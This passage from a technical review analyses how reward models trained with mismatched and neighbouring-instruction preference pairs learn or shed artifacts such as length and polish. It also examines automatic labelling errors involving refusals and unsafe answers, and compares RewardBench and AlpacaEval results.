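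| With ConvexDA | 56.5 | 53.7 | 76.1 |
| With RewardFusion | 55.6 | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| With both | 57.3 | 54.1 | 76.2 |
| Trained on contrast pairs | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |
| Humans | 82.8 | 81.7 | – |

The standard models picked the preferred answer in three quarters of ordinary pairs but barely beat chance at matching an answer to its prompt. A single model trained on all four datasets did no better, scoring 53.0% and 48.8%.

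The paper proposes two remedies, ConvexDA and RewardFusion, and neither uses mismatched pairs. ConvexDA changes the training data. It makes five versions of each example by replacing words in the answers with synonyms, maps the versions' embeddings in two dimensions, and replaces the original with a version at a corner of the outline they form, so the dataset stays the same size. RewardFusion changes how the trained model scores an answer. It finds training examples nearly identical to the new example (cosine similarity above 0.95) and averages their rewards with the new example's, weighted by similarity. Together, the two methods closed about an eighth of the gap to human performance on response consistency.

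Adding contrast pairs to the training data helped much more, raising response consistency by 10.6 points and instruction consistency by 13.5. Shen and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the training examples had the same format as the test. Even with this advantage, the model remained almost 19 points below humans on both measures.

They also trained two chatbots on Stack Exchange questions by reinforcement learning, one with the standard reward model and one with the reward model trained on contrast pairs, not the one with the two remedies. On 500 questions, human raters preferred the contrast-pair chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the standard chatbot's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The raters judged 52% of the contrast-pair chatbot's answers acceptable and 44% of the standard chatbot's.

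On a finer rating, the improvement was mostly in usefulness, which rose from 50.9% to 57.8%. Factuality barely changed (49.1% to 50.0%), and topical relevance stayed at about 92%. The standard reward model could hardly match answers to prompts, but the chatbot trained with it still stayed on topic, presumably because the language model it started from already did. The better reward model made the chatbot answer the question more directly. This supports similar donors over random ones only indirectly, because Shen and colleagues did not train a third chatbot with random donors.

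The near-chance scores come from 2023 reward models. The core models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested in 2026 scored answers clearly lower even under related prompts. When the new prompt moved the request to a different domain, 97 to 99% of answers still scored higher under the original prompt. The figure was 90 to 95% when the new prompt asked the original question and more, and lower when it asked only part of the question. These results can't be compared directly with Contrast Instructions because the datasets and the ways of finding similar prompts differ too much, but current models evidently distinguish many prompts that share a subject. They are more likely to learn something new from donors that differ from the prompt in one requirement.

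### Wrong answers from neighbouring instructions

A similar donor makes a harder test if its answer is also better written. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, combined the two in LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs for testing automatic judges. In its Neighbor subset, with 134 pairs, the wrong answer is a response to a nearby instruction. They built it in four steps:

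1. Take an instruction and find the most similar one in the same dataset whose similarity is still below a cap.
2. Get the right answer from a weak model, LLaMA-7B, responding to the original instruction.
3. Take the wrong answer from the dataset's own response to the similar instruction, which a stronger model or a person wrote.
4. Ask four ChatGPT-based judges to compare the two answers in both orders, and discard the pair if most of the eight verdicts are right.

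They then checked and corrected every surviving pair by hand. In one pair, the original instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and its neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The wrong answer explains the formula $6s^2$ in full sentences. The right answer is "96", but LLaMA-7B had written "144" and a person had to correct it. A fully automatic method would have labelled "144" as the better answer.

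Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models and a pairwise preference model. The models were right 63.5 to 70.0% of the time on ordinary pairs with clear right answers, but only 17.9%, 38.1% and 23.1% of the time on the Neighbor pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They can score this low because the wrong answer always comes from the stronger writer, so it tends to be more polished, and the last automatic step keeps the pairs in which ChatGPT chose it. A model that prefers polish is therefore wrong on most Neighbor pairs. It would score near 50% on Contrast Instructions, where neither answer is systematically more polished.

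Attention to the prompt can improve without training. GPT-4 was right on 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs when simply asked to choose the better answer. Adding a few rules, the first of which told it to prioritize whether the answer carries out the instruction, raised this to 78.7%. Two human experts agreed on 95% of a sample from LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The adversarial pairs later became part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models.

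The similar instruction can come from a language model instead of a dataset. For another subset, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an instruction that was close to the original but needed a different answer. It replaced "smaller fish to fry" with "bigger fish to fry", for example, and ChatGPT then explained the wrong idiom. This works for prompts with no close neighbour in the dataset, but GPT-4 mostly swapped a phrase for a related one, so the results were less varied. It also didn't always change the meaning. One original asks why people feel remorse over actions they consider immoral, and GPT-4's version asks why they feel guilt over behaviour they consider unethical, so a good answer to one would also answer the other.

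Preference data built to counter particular biases can improve a judge considerably. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B scored 66.3% on a benchmark of six biases after training on a base dataset and 85.0% with the OffsetBias data. Its score rose from 76.5% to 85.3% on the items about length, and from 29.2% to 50.0% on those with one instruction nested inside another. These results cover the dataset as a whole, so they don't show how much a nearby donor contributes.

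### One prompt with four donors

The preferred answer to the earlier wine question, "How do I get red wine out of wool?", is "Blot it, then soak it in cold water." The table pairs this answer with an answer from each of four invented donor prompts. In every pair, the rule labels the wine answer the winner.

| Donor | Donor's prompt | Borrowed answer | Risk of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plan three days in Lisbon. | Alfama, then Belém, then Sintra. | Very low |
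| Same topic | How do I store a wool jumper over the summer? | Wash it, fold it and seal it in a bag with cedar. | Low |
| One changed constraint | How do I get red wine out of white cotton? | Soak it in diluted bleach, then wash it hot. | Moderate |
| Paraphrase | What removes a red wine stain from a woollen jumper? | Dab it dry and rinse it in cold water with wool detergent. | High |

When the other prompt is chosen at random, the reward model learns, for example, that an answer about Lisbon doesn't belong under a question about laundry. Any model that can tell travel from laundry gets this pair right. The label, which prefers the prompt's own answer, is almost always correct. The exceptions are when the borrowed answer is so general that it fits many prompts, or when the prompt's own answer is useless or harmful.

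When the storage question is the donor, the model has to detect that the prompt is about a stain, because matching on "wool" is no longer enough. The label is still correct in most cases, since storing a jumper and cleaning it are different tasks. But a long answer to the storage question might be a thorough guide to looking after wool, with a paragraph on stains that makes it better than a one-line answer to the stain question.

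Borrowing from the cotton question gives the most informative pair. Both answers are about removing red wine from fabric, so to score the right one higher, the model has to use the word "wool" and the fact that bleach and hot water ruin it. But it matters which of the donor's answers is borrowed, because changing a constraint makes a good pair only if the borrowed answer violates the original one. If the cotton answer had been "Rinse it in cold water with a little detergent", it would have worked on wool too, and the label would be arbitrary or wrong.

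If the other prompt is a paraphrase, there is no basis for labelling a prompt's own answer as better than a borrowed one. Suppose that both records' original labels are right and that answers with the same label are equally good. There are four ways to pair an own answer with a borrowed one. The new label is right when the own preferred answer is paired with the borrowed rejected one, and wrong when the own rejected answer is paired with the borrowed preferred one. The other two pairs are ties, labelled as wins for the own answer. On average the labels contain no information about quality, and a model can fit them only by memorising which answer came with which wording.

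Similarity scores do not reliably separate the last two kinds of donor. Contrast Instructions includes two almost identical questions, one about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other about those in additive models, but their answers (cyan, magenta and yellow, or red, green and blue) are incompatible. It also includes two tweets about the quarterback EJ Manuel being picked first, and either tweet's paraphrase would nearly work for the other. Humans matched only about 83% of the answers to their prompts. Some of the errors may be due to carelessness, but some probably occurred because both answers fit.

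Neutral pairs, in which both answers are borrowed, need donor prompts that are very different from the original. Two answers from the cotton record, one recommending bleach and the other cold water, would not be a tie under the wool prompt. If the donor were a paraphrase of the original prompt, the tie label would overwrite a correct human preference. Random donors are therefore a sensible default for neutral pairs, even when a developer uses similar donors for non-contextual pairs.

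### Keeping similar donors balanced

Choosing the nearest prompt as donor also upsets the balance a shuffle keeps between each answer's wins and losses. A general question such as "How do I remove a stain?" might be the closest match for 50 other prompts, while an unusual question is the closest match for none. The general question's answers would then lose far more often than they win, and the model could learn to score them lower without using the prompt.

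One solution is to pair similar prompts and use each prompt's correct response as the mismatched response for the other. For example, "Random Access Memory" should beat "Read-Only Memory" when the prompt asks what RAM stands for, and lose to it when the prompt asks about ROM. Because each response wins once and loses once, a model that ignores the prompt can do no better than guess. Shuffling responses across prompts rarely produces this reversal, but pairing similar prompts can produce it every time.

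The same step would balance the Neighbor pairs. Training on them as they are would teach a model to prefer the less polished answer. Adding each pair again under the neighbouring instruction, where the explanation of $6s^2$ is right and "96" is wrong, means that polish no longer predicts the right answer. But both labels have to be correct, and sometimes only one is. For example, bleach is a bad answer to a question about wool, but cold water is a reasonable answer to the same question about cotton, so labelling it as the worse answer there may be wrong.

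### Matching the artifacts of the two answers

For future work, Liu and colleagues also propose matching artifacts when constructing the pairs. For length, this would mean borrowing an answer about as long as the prompt's own answer. They don't describe a procedure or report a test.

The reason to expect a benefit follows from the reward gap. Suppose that the prompt-free reward is just a preference for length, $b(y) = \lambda\,\ell(y)$. The gap between the own answer $y$ and the borrowed answer $y'$ is then

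$$\lambda\,[\ell(y) - \ell(y')] + [m(x,y) - m(x,y')]$$

If the two answers are equally long, the length term is zero for any $\lambda$, and only the prompt-related reward can separate them. In a random pair, the prompt's own answer is longer about half the time, and a model that rewards only length gets those pairs right by accident. On length-matched pairs such a model can only guess, so accuracy on them is a cleaner measure of whether a model detects relevance.

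For training, however, matching has a cost. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \lambda} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,[\ell(y) - \ell(y')]$$

which is zero when the lengths are equal. A matched pair therefore teaches relevance but does nothing to reduce a preference for length that the model learns from the original data. Unmatched pairs do reduce it, because the model is penalised whenever a longer borrowed answer outscores the right one. The neutral pairs have the same property, and there a large difference in length is an advantage, since a tie between two equally long answers contains no information about length.

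Matching is most useful in training when the choice of donors has biased the data. The surviving pairs in RRM have slightly shorter winners on average, and pairs built like those in LLMBar have less polished winners. A model could learn either bias as a new artifact. Matching the non-contextual pairs but not the neutral pairs would avoid this while still discouraging the model somewhat from favoring longer responses.

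A developer can match lengths and still borrow every answer equally often by sorting all the answers in the dataset by length, dividing them into narrow bands, and shuffling each band. Under each prompt, the original answer is the preferred response, and the answer shuffled into its place is the rejected one. Each shuffle uses every answer once as preferred and once as rejected, and the two answers in a pair are always close in length. As before, the developer has to drop pairs whose answers share a prompt.

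This works for length, bold type or anything else that software can count, but the developer has to choose the artifacts in advance. Borrowing only from the same source dataset, and from the same author or language model when the data includes that information, would match many habits of style without the developer having to list them. It would also remove the easy cases where the borrowed answer is from a different genre.

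## When the automatic labels are wrong

The rules that Liu and colleagues use to label mismatched pairs depend only on which record each answer comes from. Nobody reads the pairs. The labels are right as long as three assumptions hold:

- A borrowed answer does not fit the prompt.
- An answer written for the prompt is acceptable, even if it lost in the original data.
- Only fit to the prompt should decide which answer is better.

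### Borrowed answers that fit the prompt

A borrowed answer fits the prompt if it comes from a record with the same prompt. On average, a shuffle leaves one record in its own place, whatever the size of the dataset. That record borrows its own two answers, and the rules then label its rejected answer as better than a copy of its preferred one.

Datasets with several pairs per prompt add more of these matches. If prompt $p$ has $n_p$ of the $N$ records, the expected number of records per shuffle whose donor has the same prompt is

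$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_p n_p^2$$

When responses are shuffled across prompts, the expected number that still match their prompt is at least the average number of pairs per prompt and at most the largest number. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts and obtained 340,025 pairs, or 5.3 per prompt. Four answers make at most six pairs, so a shuffle of this dataset produces between 5.3 and 6 matches on average, including records that get their own response back.

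If each source's pairs are spread evenly over its prompts, the prompt counts in *RLHF Workflow* imply about 3.6 matches per shuffle for the whole mixture that Liu and colleagues used. A matching donor gives baseless labels to nine of a record's 14 new pairs (four non-contextual and five neutral). Two shuffles produce about 64 baseless labels among 9.8 million pairs, which is negligible.

Answers that fit many prompts are a larger problem. For example, the prompt "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" might be paired with its own answer, which gives full instructions, and a borrowed "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The rules mark the instructions as the better answer, although the refusal is better. If the same refusal is paired with the wine question, the label is correct because the refusal is useless there. A stock refusal therefore causes a wrong label mainly when the prompt is harmful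 and its own answer complies.

About 3.4% of the mixture comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training. For a rough estimate, suppose that all its prompts are harmful, that 80% of its answers comply, and that 2% of all answers in the mixture are stock refusals. In about 3,000 of the 5.6 million non-contextual pairs, a harmful answer would then be labeled as better than a refusal. That is a hundred times as many wrong non-contextual labels as shared prompts cause, but only one pair in 1,800. The filter would increase the share of these wrong labels, because they contradict the scores of an ordinary reward model that has learned to prefer refusals for harmful prompts.

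The 2% is a guess, and the true figure depends on how many refusals are generic. A refusal that gives a reason usually names the request, so it fits fewer prompts. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) separates blunt refusals from those that give a principled explanation or an alternative. In baseline output from five open models, 58.5% of refusals were blunt on one test set, but only 8.2% on medical questions and 5.2% on financial ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that most refusals in a sample from a safety-training dataset continue with a reason. However, *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) found many refusals without a stated reason in public training data.

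Clarifying questions cause the same error when prompts are vague. Von Recum and colleagues define a refusal category for prompts that leave out necessary information, such as a request for a bug fix without the code. "Could you paste the code?", borrowed from another prompt, is a better reply to that request than an invented fix, but the rules label it as worse. Greetings cause the same error on a smaller scale, since "Hello! How can I help?" suits any prompt that only says hello.

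### Rejected answers that should not win

Suppose the rejected answer to the wine question had been "Soak it in bleach mixed with ammonia," a mixture that gives off toxic gas and could put the reader in hospital. If the borrowed answer is the Lisbon itinerary, the rules label the bleach answer the winner, even though the itinerary, while useless, would do no harm.

How often this happens depends on the dataset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a language model to judge the answers in two popular safety datasets. The model rated 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe, which supports the assumption that rejected answers are usually acceptable. But it rated 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. In that dataset, the preferred answer is only the safer of the two, and both can be harmful.

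For such records, the winner can be unsafe in all eight non-contextual pairs, not just the four where the rejected answer wins. If 82% of both the preferred and the rejected PKU-SafeRLHF answers in Liu and colleagues' mixture are unsafe, about 177,000 pairs in the unfiltered data have an unsafe winner, or roughly 3% of all non-contextual pairs.

The harmless half of HH-RLHF also has relative labels. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), annotators had to pick the more harmful of two answers and ignore everything else, so the preferred answer isn't necessarily acceptable. Liu and colleagues list only the helpful half among their sources.

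Safety is the most serious case, but a rejected answer can also be wrong or worthless. Liu and colleagues trust rejected answers because they usually come from a language model. That reason does not apply to the 93,301 pairs from SHP, where Reddit users wrote both answers.

The losing response in these pairs is usually off topic, so the labels don't directly teach a model to prefer harmful instructions to a refusal, but they can do so indirectly. If the model learns to give a bonus to anything on the prompt's subject, it will give the bonus to the lock-picking instructions but may not give it to "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Lu and colleagues switch off part of their method in some cases because safe refusals can look off topic.

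### Ties between safe and unsafe answers

Suppose the lock question is the donor for the wine question, and its two answers are a refusal and instructions for breaking in. Neither helps with the stain, so the rules label them a tie, but most people would still prefer the refusal. If the donor is instead a medical question with a true and a false answer, the rules again label them a tie, even though the false one could mislead the reader under any prompt.

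If neutral pairs weaken a model's preference for length among on-topic answers, these ties should weaken its preference for safety too. Liu and colleagues found better safety accuracy in their nine-billion-parameter RRM but not in a smaller one, and suggested that safety may be partly "context-free".

### The two proposed repairs

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues raise the safety problem themselves, both for unsafe winners and for ties between a safe and an unsafe answer. They propose two repairs and leave both to future work:

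- Score the winning answer in each new pair with a trained safety model, and discard the pair if the score is low.
- Use AI feedback to check that winners are good answers and that the labels follow fixed rules about qualities such as safety, style and factuality. Their example is Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers against written principles.

The safety filter would remove the bleach answer as a winner, but it would not change the ties, which have no winner to score. For those, a developer would have to score both borrowed answers and discard or relabel the pair if only one is safe.

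The filter would also change what the reward model learns from the non-contextual pairs. Every answer is preferred in four of these pairs and rejected in four without the filter, but with it, an unsafe answer is never preferred and is still rejected in the four pairs where other records borrow it. The reward model can then reduce its loss by scoring unsafe answers lower under every prompt. The developer probably wants this, but it abandons the assumption that only fit matters. If the safety model wrongly flags answers about medication, for example, the reward model will learn to penalise them too.

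Liu and colleagues suggest either a model that scores single answers or a Bradley-Terry model. The single-answer model is better suited to a filter with one fixed threshold, because raw Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts. Some datasets already contain the labels or ratings a filter needs. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides safety labels for individual question-answer pairs, and Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following.

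Nobody appears to have published a test of either repair on mismatched pairs, but developers do filter ordinary pairs for safety. *InSPO* (2025) describes removing UltraFeedback examples that a safety classifier flagged, and Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. Mismatched pairs need a weaker condition, since the preferred answer should be safe but the rejected one can be safe too.

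Srivastava and colleagues come closest to the AI-feedback repair. They have a language model identify the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality, and rewrite an answer to be better or worse in one of them. They then label the better version as preferred. But they still label every pair under an unrelated question as a tie, even when the language model deliberately made one answer worse than the other, for example by making it less accurate.

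### Can an answer be better under any prompt?

The repairs assume that some of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt is legitimate. Harmlessness is the clearest candidate. Ji and colleagues label it separately from helpfulness, and *CourtGuard* (2026) describes their safety labels as mainly about the response, so a dialogue with a harmful prompt can still count as safe if the answer avoids enabling harm. Truthfulness is another candidate, since a false claim about a drug dose is false whatever the prompt asks.

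The opposing argument is that the value of these qualities also depends on the request. The safety data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open language model, reward safe answers to harmful prompts but treat needless refusals of safe prompts as rejected answers. *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (2025) describes replies that are harmless in isolation but unsafe in the context of a particular image and text. For example, "Yes, take two more" could be good advice about biscuits but fatal advice about pills. Truth can depend on the question too. "It is 12" is the right answer for 15% of 80 but not for 15% of 90.

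These examples show that a quality's value varies between prompts, but not that it averages to zero. Break-in instructions are a worse answer than a refusal for both the lock question and the wine question, so a tie is the wrong label for either prompt. The examples support judging both answers under the current prompt more than they support automatically labelling them a tie.

Letting a judge break ties can reintroduce artifacts. A person or language model asked which of two irrelevant answers is better might choose the longer one. Liu and colleagues include style in their list of possible rules, but a rule that favoured well-formatted answers would defeat much of the purpose of neutral pairs. Limiting the rules to safety and factual accuracy avoids most of this risk.

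One way to combine safety and fit is to judge safety first. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) does this in its evaluation, which scores helpfulness only for safe answers and gives flat refusals and off-topic answers the same lowest score. Judging mismatched pairs in this order would change three of the five labels below.

| Pair under the current prompt | Automatic label | Label with safety first |
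|---|---|---|
| Safe own answer, any borrowed answer | Own answer wins | Own answer wins |
| Unsafe own answer, safe borrowed answer | Own answer wins | Borrowed answer wins |
| Unsafe own answer, unsafe borrowed answer | Own answer wins | Discard |
| Safe borrowed answer, unsafe borrowed answer | Tie | Safe answer wins |
| Two safe borrowed answers | Tie | Tie |

The second row ranks an itinerary above harmful instructions, which is defensible but could teach a model that changing the subject is a good way to decline. A developer worried about this could discard those pairs too. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) gives even a stock refusal of a harmful request the lowest relevance score, because such a reply doesn't acknowledge the request, explain the refusal or offer a safe alternative.

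### Checks before training

The easiest check is to discard pairs whose donor has the same prompt, ignoring capitalisation, spacing and punctuation. The check should compare prompts across the whole mixture, not just within each source. Liu and colleagues' mixture includes UltraFeedback and another source that uses prompts from OpenOrca. UltraFeedback and OpenOrca both draw on FLAN, a large collection of language tasks, so some prompts may occur in both.

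The next check is to read a sample of the pairs. A purely random sample would contain few of the risky ones, so it makes sense to sample separately from several groups:

- the prompt's own preferred answer against a borrowed one
- the prompt's own rejected answer against a borrowed one
- two answers from one donor
- two answers from different donors
- any pair that contains a refusal or a clarifying question
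- any pair with a prompt or an answer from a safety dataset

The person checking each pair should choose a winner or a tie before seeing the automatic label. If 300 random pairs from a group contain no errors, the error rate in that group is probably below 1%. The sample should come from the pairs that pass the filter, because wrong labels collect there and the reward model will train on those pairs.

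Searching for stock phrases is an unreliable way to find refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares phrase matching with a judge's verdicts. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching counted 32.8% of responses as refusals and the judge counted 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style, phrase matching found 7.0% and the judge found 11.5%. A language-model judge or a trained classifier is a better choice. Von Recum and colleagues released classifiers that sort refusals by reason, which could help predict which prompts a refusal would fit. The categories are only a rough guide, since four annotators all agreed on just 27% of a deliberately varied set.

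Once a developer has found the refusals, the simplest option is to leave them out of the added pairs entirely. If they were excluded only as borrowed answers, they would still win pairs under their own prompts but never lose under others, so the model could learn to reward refusals everywhere. The original pairs can stay as they are because their labels come from a direct comparison.

Relabelling takes more work but keeps useful training data. A refusal borrowed from another prompt becomes the preferred response if the new prompt is harmful and its own answer complies, as with the lock question. The same refusal remains the rejected response if the new prompt is harmless and its own answer is useful, as with the wine question.

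## What the experiments found

Four papers use RewardBench to compare an ordinary reward model with an RRM trained on the same preference data. The RRM is more accurate in 13 of the 14 comparisons and equally accurate in the other. The gain is usually a few percentage points. In the original experiment, nearly all of the gain comes from one category of test pairs.

### The original comparison

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the better one higher. The prompts fall into four categories: Chat, which has easy comparisons; Chat Hard, which has trickier ones; Safety, which tests when a model should refuse; and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues report the plain average of the four category scores as the overall score.

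| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Gemma-2-9b-it | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| RRM, Gemma-2-9b-it | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |
| Ordinary, Gemma-2-2b-it | 96.49 | 42.54 | 72.70 | 72.30 | 71.01 |
| RRM, Gemma-2-2b-it | 97.21 | 49.01 | 72.71 | 70.08 | 72.25 |

The larger RRM gains 3.54 points on average. Each category counts for a quarter of the average, so the 14.03-point rise in Chat Hard contributes 3.51 of them. The gain in Safety roughly offsets the losses in Chat and Reasoning. In the smaller models, Chat Hard contributes 1.62 points and the other categories together take away 0.38, which leaves 1.24. (The caption to the smaller models' results gives the improvement as 1.75%, which is the same gain as a share of the ordinary model's score.)

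Liu and colleagues suggest that the Reasoning score drops because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain an unchanged score, but not a four-point drop. The neutral pairs may be another cause. About a fifth of the original mixture, before cleaning, comes from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. When a donor record contains a correct solution and a faulty one, the rules label them a tie under any other prompt, which could weaken the model's preference for sound reasoning across all prompts. If so, the effect is not general, because the Reasoning score usually rises when other groups train an RRM.

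### What Chat Hard measures

Chat Hard has 456 pairs, including all 419 from LLMBar, a dataset that Zeng and colleagues built to test automatic judges. In 226 of the LLMBar pairs, the wrong answer is a reply to a different instruction, either a similar one from the same dataset (134 pairs) or one that GPT-4 altered (92 pairs). These are non-contextual pairs whose wrong answers come from similar instructions, so about half of Chat Hard has the same form as the pairs an RRM trains on.

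The gain is still meaningful despite the resemblance, because an RRM's own donors are random and it can't get these pairs right just by noticing a change of topic. But it could gain on them without getting better at judging whether a response follows the instruction. The wrong answer in the Neighbor pairs tends to be the more polished one, and the reward models that Zeng and colleagues tested got only 18 to 38% of those pairs right. A model that merely stopped favouring polish would rise to about 50%.

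Losing a preference for polish could account for much of the improvement. The larger RRM gets 299 Chat Hard pairs right, 64 more than the ordinary model's 235. If the ordinary model were right on 30% of the 226 pairs with a changed instruction, and the RRM on 50%, those pairs would account for 45 of the 64. Losing that preference is still a real improvement, since polish is an artifact, but it is different from learning to notice that an answer explains a formula when the prompt asks for a number. Liu and colleagues report only the category total, which doesn't show which of these changes occurred. Scoring each pair again under the instruction its wrong answer was written for would distinguish them, because the polished answer is the right one under that instruction.

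### Answers chosen with each reward model

Liu and colleagues also test whether the RRM leads to better answers. For best-of-n, Gemma-2-9b-it generates 8 or 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. For DPO, Gemma-2-9b-it generates five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, the reward model compares all ten possible pairs, and the best and worst answers become a training pair.

The main benchmark is AlpacaEval-2, on which an automatic judge compares each answer with GPT-4's. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the part of the judge's preference that length explains. The experiments also test the DPO policies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge scores out of 10.

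| Reward model | Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best-of-8 | 36.87 | 50.14 | 3,072 | – |
| RRM | Best-of-8 | 47.68 | 53.19 | 1,770 | – |
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 | – |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 | – |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 | 8.39 |
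| RRM | DPO | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without neutral pairs | DPO | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 | 8.44 |

Compared with the ordinary model, the RRM raises the length-controlled win rate by 11 to 22 points and shortens the answers by 29 to 42%. The plain win rate rises by only 2 to 5 points, so most of the length-controlled gain comes from the regression's adjustment for shorter answers. Even without that adjustment, the RRM makes answers much shorter with no loss in judged quality.

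Liu and colleagues don't report how Gemma-2-9b-it does without a reward model. The ordinary reward model may have made its answers worse by selecting for length. If so, part of the RRM's advantage is that it avoided this damage. The paper also doesn't report the average length of the unselected answers, so it is unclear whether the RRM ignores length or prefers short answers.

The results are similar when two-billion-parameter reward models rank answers from the same nine-billion-parameter model. With the RRM, the length-controlled win rate rises from 44.21% to 54.37% for best-of-8 and from 47.32% to 60.42% for best-of-64. The plain win rate rises from 45.83% to 47.19% for best-of-8 and from 52.23% to 56.50% for best-of-64.

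The small ordinary model scores almost ten points lower than the large one on RewardBench, but its length-controlled win rate for best-of-8 is higher, at 44.21% against 36.87%. The answers it picks are also shorter, averaging 2,264 characters against 3,072. RewardBench accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how strongly a reward model favors long answers.

ODIN learns a separate length reward so that its quality reward doesn't have to depend on length. Liu and colleagues trained it on the same data as the ordinary model. ODIN produces the shortest answers, but the RRM beats it by 4 points on the length-controlled win rate and by 6 on the plain one, so brevity alone can't explain the RRM's advantage on AlpacaEval-2. On MT-Bench the two are close. The RRM scores slightly higher in the first turn (8.70 to 8.66), and ODIN scores higher in the second (8.13 to 7.87).

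### Leaving out the neutral pairs

Dropping the neutral pairs from training changes very little. The length-controlled win rate falls by 0.76 points, the plain win rate by 0.07, and the average length by one character. Liu and colleagues describe this as a slight loss of quality. On MT-Bench, though, the overall score rises from 8.31 to 8.44 without the neutral pairs, because the second-turn score rises from 7.87 to 8.21. With one run of each version and no measure of spread, these differences are too small to show whether the neutral pairs help or hurt.

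This result doesn't fit the theory well, since in the theory the neutral pairs act most directly on the prompt-free reward. The filtered non-contextual pairs may already have most of that effect. The neutral pairs may also have a benefit that doesn't show up when DPO policies are tested on these two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues give no RewardBench scores for the version without neutral pairs, and they didn't train a version with neutral pairs alone.

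Srivastava and colleagues found more benefit from ties. Every version of their method that included some kind of neutral pair was more robust than the version with none. Their other added pairs compare two relevant answers that differ in one quality, which may have left more for ties to correct than there is in an RRM.

### Planted artifacts

In the two most direct tests of whether the method removes an artifact, Liu and colleagues added one to the data. In the first, they added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the winning answers, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. They sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval-2 prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the prefix to a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of them, and counted how often the answer each reward model scored highest had the prefix.

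Because the prefix is added at random with probability $p$, a reward model that ignores it picks a prefixed answer with probability $p$. A reward model that always picks a prefixed answer when there is one does so with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, where $n$ is the number of candidates. For $p = 10\%$, the first model picks a prefixed answer 10% of the time regardless of $n$, while the second does so 57% of the time with eight candidates and 99.9% of the time with 64. Sampling more candidates therefore magnifies even a moderate preference for the prefix.

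The RRM was more robust to the prefix than the ordinary model for both best-of-8 and best-of-64. In the second test, Liu and colleagues put 10% of winning answers in bold, then appended an emoji with a 10% chance. They added only the emoji to the candidate answers, and the RRM was again more robust.

The main theoretical doubt about mismatched pairs is that a model could fit all of them and still favour an artifact among on-topic answers. In best-of-n, every candidate answers the same prompt, so an RRM that had lost its preference for the prefix only on irrelevant answers would have picked prefixed answers as often as the ordinary model did. It picked them less often, so some of the correction carries over from mismatched pairs to the on-topic comparisons a reward model makes in use. The shorter best-of-n answers also support this conclusion.

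The tests are still easier than real data. The planted prefix has nothing to do with quality, so removing a preference for it can't make a reward model worse at judging quality, whereas removing a preference for length might. The experiments also lack a third reward model, trained on the unaltered data, to show how much the models would have favored the prefix anyway. Without one, it's hard to say what share of the planted preference the RRM removed.

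### Results from other groups

Three other papers compare their own method with both an RRM and an ordinary reward model. The researchers had little reason to tune either baseline as carefully as their own method, so the comparison between the two baselines should be reasonably fair. Mao and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on 300,000 pairs from the same mixture as Liu and colleagues, and others on SHP, the Reddit dataset, alone. Lu and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on 70,000 pairs from the mixture. Srivastava and colleagues, whose lead authors work at Google DeepMind like most of the RRM team, trained both kinds of model on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

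The table gives the plain average on RewardBench and the change in three of its categories, in percentage points.

| Source | Starting model | Type | Original pairs | Average, ordinary → RRM | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 700,000 | 80.6 → 84.2 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 700,000 | 71.0 → 72.3 | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
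| Mao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Bradley-Terry | 300,000 | 72 → 77 | +6 | +8 | +4 |
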